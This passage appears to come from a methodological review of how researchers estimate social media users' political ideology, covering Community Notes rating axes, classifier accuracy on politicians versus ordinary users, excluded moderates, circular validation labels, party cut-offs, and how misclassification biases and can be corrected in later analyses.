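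In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the note positions with the politics, estimated from follows, of the people whose posts the notes corrected. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. In all 13 countries they examined, the system's single axis matched the main political divide on X.

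One axis can match the main divide and still miss a second one. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, gave each rater and note two positions instead of one, so that the last term became fᵤ₁fₙ₁ + fᵤ₂fₙ₂. They fitted this model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. To find out how many axes the data supported, they used a smaller, more recent set of 55.7 million ratings, hid 2% of them and measured how well each version of the model predicted the hidden ones:

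| Number of axes | Typical error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| Three | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second axis improves predictions of hidden ratings about a quarter as much as the first does, and the third adds almost nothing. This test is needed because a model will produce a second axis even from random data. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, the second axis still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions, but it didn't improve the predictions.

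The researchers call the first axis left-right and the second trust in institutions. Notes about immigration divided raters most on the first axis but averaged near zero on the second. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine were furthest from zero on the second axis. The labels are informed guesses, since the researchers had no survey of the raters' politics or trust.

In a further test, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on these two subjects. The second axis improved the predictions considerably, so it doesn't just reflect which topics people rate. But this second axis had a correlation of only 0.26, ignoring sign, with each of the original axes. The test is therefore better evidence that a second dimension exists than that "trust" is the right name for it.

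A one-axis model loses this information and treats a note that divides raters by trust but not by party as one that people generally find less helpful. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse.

Andreou and Sirivianos argue that ratings avoid a weakness of follows and other network data, which reflect people's social circles as well as their beliefs. They are partly right, since someone may follow a local politician because a friend does, while someone who rates a note unhelpful is judging a particular claim.

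It isn't a pure measure of belief, though. Raters choose which notes to rate, and what they see on X probably depends on whom they follow. They may also reject an accurate note because it embarrasses a politician they like. The groups that X assigns to raters by region, country or language still account for 7.1% of the variation on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the first. The most active tenth of raters also supplied 61.5% of the ratings.

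Researchers also can't easily use these positions to score a particular account, because X publishes the ratings under pseudonyms. They can't look up the Ohio user even if she rates notes, or check a rater's position against the accounts that person follows.

### What one score means in the United States

A single axis captures more of the variation in people's political views when their positions on different issues are more strongly correlated. If economic and social positions have equal variance and correlation r, the best single axis captures (1 + r)/2 of the total variation. This is 90% when r is 0.8 and 60% when r is 0.2.

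American politics is closer to the first case, at least among politicians, so a score well to the left or right usually gives some indication of a person's views on both taxes and abortion. But the research Barberá cites for this is about Congress, and ordinary users' views may be less consistent across issues. Party discipline can also make politicians look more consistent than they are. As Andreou and Sirivianos note, earlier work on roll calls found that one axis can fit the votes of polarised parties well even if the legislators disagree among themselves on several issues.

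Scores near zero are the hardest to interpret. Here are three invented voters, with a single score that averages their economic and social positions:

| Voter | Economic position | Social position | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Libertarian | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Social conservative who wants a larger welfare state | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal abortion disagrees on both issues with a social conservative who wants high taxes and a ban on abortion. Neither is a moderate, and they disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a moderate.

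Anti-establishment voters can also score near the middle. Someone who follows Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump because both attack party elites will get a score between theirs, even if that person despises centrist politicians.

Surveys can distinguish between people with the same left-right score by asking about each subject separately. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) scored 2.1 million people in 155 countries on five dimensions, including economic views, social liberalism and anti-elite sentiment. Its measure of anti-elite sentiment was more reliable (0.83, where 1 is perfect) than its measure of economic left and right (0.74). A researcher studying American moderates on social media needs survey answers like these, or a second axis, to tell them apart from libertarians and anti-establishment voters with the same left-right score.

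## How far reported accuracy carries over to ordinary users

Most accuracy tests leave out moderates, who are hard to interpret on a single axis, and people who rarely mention politics. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) measured how much the choice of test users affects accuracy. They ran a text classifier that Ruths had helped to develop, with a reported accuracy of 93%, on three groups of American Twitter users.

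The politicians were governors, senators and representatives. The active users had declared a party or ideology in their profiles. The ordinary users came from a random sample of 10,000 people whose profiles mentioned no party. For 1,500 of these, five paid workers read up to ten tweets with politically neutral hashtags and guessed the user's party. Cohen and Ruths kept only users whom at least three workers assigned to the same party. That left 262 users by one count in the paper and 327 by another.

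| Group | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | Share of those errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 51% | 82% |
| Active users | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Ordinary users | 68% | 60% | 20% |

For ordinary users, the classifier was only slightly better than calling everyone a Democrat. These users were also easier to classify than most, because they tweeted about politics clearly enough for workers to agree on their party, which was true of only about a fifth of the 1,500. Some of the apparent errors may be the workers' mistakes, since the workers saw ten tweets per user and the classifier had up to 1,000.

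Ordinary users give a classifier less partisan vocabulary to learn from than politicians do. Hashtags that strongly distinguished the parties appeared in 44% of politicians' tweets but 24% of ordinary users'. The topics that Republicans and Democrats wrote about overlapped by 37% among politicians and 61% among ordinary users.

Cohen and Ruths also trained the classifier on one group and tested it on another. The paper doesn't make clear which group the classifier was trained on for each figure, so the table gives both figures without naming the training group.

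| Groups | Accuracy in one direction | Accuracy in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and active users | 72% | 62% |
| Active and ordinary users | 69% | 57% |
| Politicians and ordinary users | 66% | 54% |

The paper's introduction reports 11% accuracy on ordinary users for a classifier trained on politicians, but the paper's detailed results are all at least 54%. The 11% figure is hard to believe, because reversing the classifier's answers would make them right 89% of the time.

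### Newer tests

Pelrine and colleagues found that some signals carry over from politicians to the public much better than others. They labelled members of the public by spreading known party labels through a network, starting either from other members of the public or from politicians:

| Signal | Starting from the public | Starting from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 97.5% | 96.5% |
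| Retweets | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| Hashtags | 92.6% | 82.1% |
| Quotes | 96.7% | 67.8% |
| Mentions | 92.0% | 58.2% |

Politicians' party labels are public and work well with follows and retweets. They work badly with quotes and mentions, perhaps because politicians often use these to rebut opponents.

But everyone in this "public" had a party-related word in their profile, so they are more like Cohen and Ruths's active users than the ordinary users in that study. The results therefore show that a classifier trained on politicians can classify open partisans, but not that it can classify most people on Twitter.

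Accuracy varies a good deal with the people tested even when the method stays the same. These are results for Barberá's follow-based score:

| People tested | Correct |
|---|---|
| Users with a party word in their profile | 96% |
| Campaign donors | about 95% |
| People who had stated a party in a 2017 experiment | about 85% |
| Users with party registration records | 78% |

Pelrine and colleagues cite the last figure, which comes from a test on about 42,000 users. They call this test much harder because it had few restrictions on who could be included. The age of the data also differs between rows, so the type of user may not explain the whole gap.

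Accuracy also depends on the number of parties. Among Canadian users, the best method picked the correct party out of five 76.5% of the time. Grouping the parties into left and right raised a similar method's accuracy from 76% to 87%. Pelrine and colleagues had less data per user for Canada than for the United States, which probably explains much of the remaining gap in accuracy between the two countries.

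### Users the method can't score

Suppose a method is right about 95% of the users it can score, but can score only 30% of them. If a researcher needs a label for everyone and tosses a coin for the rest, the labels are right for

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 63.5%

of users. A method that covers everybody and is right 65% of the time would do better. Follows gave a score to only 13% of Wojcieszak and colleagues' random sample, so even at 95% accuracy, the same calculation would give 56%.

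Pelrine and colleagues report coverage as well as accuracy. The last column adds coin tosses for the users without a score:

| Signal | Coverage | Accuracy where it gives a label | Accuracy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Quotes | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Follow-based score | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| Retweets | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Language model trained on tweets | 100% | 96% | 96% |

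Coverage was high because these users were very political. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) likewise reports 91% coverage and 86% accuracy for people who had stated their politics in their profiles, after excluding those with ambiguous profiles.

Most researchers drop the users they can't score instead of guessing their ideology. This keeps the labels accurate, but the findings apply only to the users who remain, such as the 481 of 1,341 respondents in Eady and colleagues' survey test.

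### Moderates left out of the test

An accuracy test that includes only liberals and conservatives leaves out the errors a two-way classifier makes on moderates. Suppose that out of 100 users, 35 are liberal, 35 are conservative and 30 are moderate. A classifier that labels 90% of the liberals and conservatives correctly will have a reported accuracy of 90%. Across all 100 users, it will label only 63 correctly, because it must call every moderate either liberal or conservative.

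Researchers leave moderates out at different stages. Pelrine and colleagues dropped 70 of the 2,000 users whose profiles they had checked by hand, including some who described themselves as independent or apolitical. Lee and colleagues used only the 3,511 of 42,906 Debate.org debaters who had stated a preference for one of the two main parties. *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* (2023) scored users from 0 for liberal to 1 for conservative, and trained its text classifier only on those who scored at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The classifier then labeled everyone else liberal or conservative.

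The language model POLITICS was right less than half the time when its developers used it to sort Twitter users into left, right and centre. Pelrine and colleagues trained it further on their own data and tested it only on Democrats and Republicans, where it scored 97.8%, the best result of all the methods they compared. Leaving out centrists accounts for only part of the improvement, because the users and the training also differed.

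In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued that prediction had so far succeeded only in telling publicly declared liberals from publicly declared conservatives. They instead asked users to place themselves on a seven-point scale, which let them study moderates too.

### Labels made from the signal being tested

Testing a method requires labels from an independent source. Manickam and colleagues had no independent information about their users' politics, so they took the average position of the websites each user had shared as the true answer. Their model had estimated the websites' positions and had also used those shares to place the users. The users' estimated positions were therefore likely to match these averages closely, whether or not they reflected anyone's politics. The test of the websites was sounder because it used outside ratings from Media Bias/Fact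 Check.

More often, the labels come from a closely related signal. Lyu and Luo (2022), in *Understanding Political Polarization via Jointly Modeling Users, Connections and Multimodal Contents*, built a model that uses users' profiles, posts, images and retweets. To test it, they counted how many right-leaning (R) and left-leaning (L) journalists and media accounts each of 11,038 users followed, and took (R − L)/(R + L) as the user's true position. They required each user to follow at least five of these accounts.

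The model didn't use follow data, so the test isn't fully circular, but it measures how well posts and retweets predict follows. If a liberal reporter follows mostly conservative media for work, the test treats "conservative" as the correct label and counts "liberal" as an error.

*Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion* describes its labels as 83% and 81% accurate, but these figures measure how often the labels agree with two sets of follow-based scores. The 0.91 correlation between retweet-based and follow-based scores in Rao and colleagues' study also measures agreement between two estimates. Two scores can agree more often than they are right if they share mistakes, as can two language models that label the same posts.

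Lee and colleagues avoided the most direct circularity in their Reddit test by discarding comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, the two forums that supplied the labels. However, they had chosen people whose comments other partisans liked, and such people probably sound partisan elsewhere too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for broader populations.

Errors in the labels also affect the measured accuracy. *Visualizing Communication on Social Media* (2012) trained a classifier on labels from retweet groups, which an earlier study had found to be right for 87.3% of users. The classifier reproduced 85% of the labels, and the researchers multiplied the two figures to estimate its true accuracy at roughly 74%. If the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, this estimate is slightly too low, because with only two classes the classifier is right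 whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. Adding those cases (0.15 × 0.127) brings the estimate to 76%.

### Cut-offs that turn a score into a party

Many studies need party labels instead of ideology scores, so researchers have to choose a cutoff score between the parties. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025), Brown, Ventura and colleagues compared the politics of people's neighbours with the politics of the accounts they follow. They matched about 950,000 Twitter users to voter records and gave follow-based scores to the accounts those users followed.

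Among the matched voters, 90% of Democrats scored below −0.35 and 90% of Republicans scored above 0.04. The study used these values as cut-offs, counting every followed account at −0.35 or lower as a Democrat, every account at 0.04 or higher as a Republican, and the rest as non-partisan.

The 90% isn't a measure of accuracy, because Brown and colleagues chose the cut-offs to produce it. We also can't tell from it how many of the accounts above 0.04 are really Republican. If 5% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans scored above 0.04, then in a group of accounts that was 80% Democratic and 20% Republican, about 18% of those labelled Republican would be Democrats. Brown and colleagues also derived the cut-offs from registered voters but applied them to the accounts those voters follow, which may include organisations, foreigners and people who don't vote.

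Brown and colleagues conclude that Americans are less segregated by party online than where they live. They found that fellow Democrats made up 71% of the median Democrat's 1,000 nearest neighbours and 66% of the accounts they followed. For the median Republican, the shares of fellow Republicans were 57% and 51%.

Gaps of five or six points are small enough for the choice of cut-offs to matter. Suppose a Democrat follows 100 scored accounts, with 66 classified as Democrats, 8 as non-partisan and 26 as Republicans. If a higher cut-off reclassified six of the non-partisans as Democrats, the Democratic share would rise to 72%, and this person would be more segregated online than the median Democrat is offline. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs may affect their results. The checks described in the main article vary the number of neighbours and the method of estimating party for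 unaffiliated voters.

Other researchers draw the lines quite differently. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) divides a scale from −3 to 3 into three equal parts "for simplicity", which puts the boundaries at −1 and +1. Here is how three studies would label the same two scores:

| Study | A score of +0.5 | A score of +1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Republican | Republican |
| *Election Polls on Social Media* | Moderate | Right |
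| Wojcieszak and colleagues | Moderate | Moderate |

The three scales have somewhat different zeros and units, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But a reader who sees only the labels could easily think the studies counted the same kind of people.

### What the errors do to later findings

Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives share a certain story, a difference of 20 points. The two groups are the same size, and a classifier mislabels a random 15% of each. The group it labels liberal is then 85% liberal and 15% conservative, so 57% of its members share the story (0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40). In the group it labels conservative, 43% do. The measured difference is 14 points, or 70% of the true difference.

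Labelling errors shrink the measured difference between groups more when the groups are unequal in size. If 80% of users are liberals and the error rate is still 15%, about 41% of the users labelled conservative are really liberals. The same 20-point difference then appears as 11 points.

Labeling errors distort measures of who interacts with whom even more, because each tie involves two people and either could be mislabeled. If 95% of retweets stay within one side and 15% of users have the wrong label, only 72% of retweets will appear to stay within one side. Pelrine and colleagues tested this effect on real retweets by swapping labels at random and measuring how separate the two parties looked. The parties looked about half as separate at the lowest accuracy in the published literature as at the highest.

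This kind of error could also explain part of Brown and colleagues' result, because mislabelling alone could make Democrats look less segregated online than offline. If 71% of the accounts a Democrat follows really belong to Democrats and a random 10% of all the accounts are labelled with the wrong party, the measured share is 67%, close to the 66% they found. The same error would explain much less of the Republican gap, since it turns 57% into 56%. The figures for neighbours also contain errors, because some voters don't register with a party, but the party of many others is on record.

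Errors that depend on users' behaviour can exaggerate differences, whereas random errors usually hide them. The effect of random errors leads many researchers to think of error as a cautious bias. But if nobody on a platform cared about party, each user might make five political retweets by tossing a coin between the two sides. A researcher who labelled each user by the side they retweeted more would then find that users retweeted their own side 69% of the time on average, because the labels were based on the same random retweets.

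Errors can also exaggerate polarisation when they depend on how extreme or active users are. Suppose half of a platform's users are strong partisans, who retweet their own side 95% of the time, and half are mild partisans, who do so 65% of the time. The average across all users is 80%. If a method can score every strong partisan but only one in five mild ones, because mild partisans follow fewer politicians, the average among scored users is 90%.

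TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, show that classification errors can produce a false finding. Their example is Perspective, a Google tool that detects toxic comments, which agreed with human labels 92% of the time on 448,000 comments. It wrongly flagged comments more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When they used Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, other things being equal, but this relationship disappeared with the human labels. In one of their simulations, systematic errors reversed the direction of an effect.

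Random errors reliably understate a relationship only in a simple linear analysis of two variables. When a study includes several explanatory variables, as most studies of ideology do, random errors can inflate some of the results.

### Correcting for the errors

If a researcher knows the error rates, simple cases are easy to correct. In the example with equal groups, dividing the measured 14 points by 0.70 recovers the true 20. For the share of conservatives on a platform, the formula is:

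true share = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the proportion of liberals the classifier labels conservative, and m is the proportion of conservatives it labels liberal. If both are 15% and the classifier labels 29% of users conservative, the true share of conservatives is 20%.

The error rates must come from a validation sample, a group of users whose politics the researcher knows from another source, such as a survey. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four ways of using such a sample in a statistical analysis. Their simulated classifiers were right only 72% to 74% of the time, and the validation samples had 100 to 400 cases. The table applies their results to studies that use ideology to explain something else, such as sharing false news, and to studies that try to explain ideology itself.

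| Method | What it does | Ideology explains something else | Ideology is what the study explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Replaces each label with a prediction of the true value | Works if errors don't depend on the outcome | Not designed for this |
| Multiple imputation | Fills in the unknown true labels many times and pools the results | Works, but less precisely | Stays biased |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Adjusts the analysis using published error rates | Stays biased | Stays biased |
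| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Models how the errors depend on the other variables | Works | Works |

The last method, their own, uses the validation sample to estimate how likely each label is, given a person's true politics and other characteristics. For people outside that sample, it considers both possible true labels and weights each by its probability. It needs a correct model of the errors, so a researcher who overlooks that inactive users are harder to classify may still get a biased result.

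TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing the validation sample by itself first, because doing so gave unbiased results in every simulation and may be precise enough. In a review of 48 studies that used text classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected for classification errors.

A validation sample for ideology is hard to collect because enough respondents have to agree to link their survey answers to their accounts. With 200 respondents and a measured error rate of 15%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%, so the corrected difference in the earlier example could be from 17.5 to 23 points. The corrections also assume the survey answers are correct, but those contain errors too.

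The sample must also resemble the users in the study, including moderates and people who rarely post about politics. If a researcher validates the classifier only on open partisans and finds a 5% error rate, but the rate among all users is 15%, the correction will raise the measured 14 points to 15.6 instead of 20.
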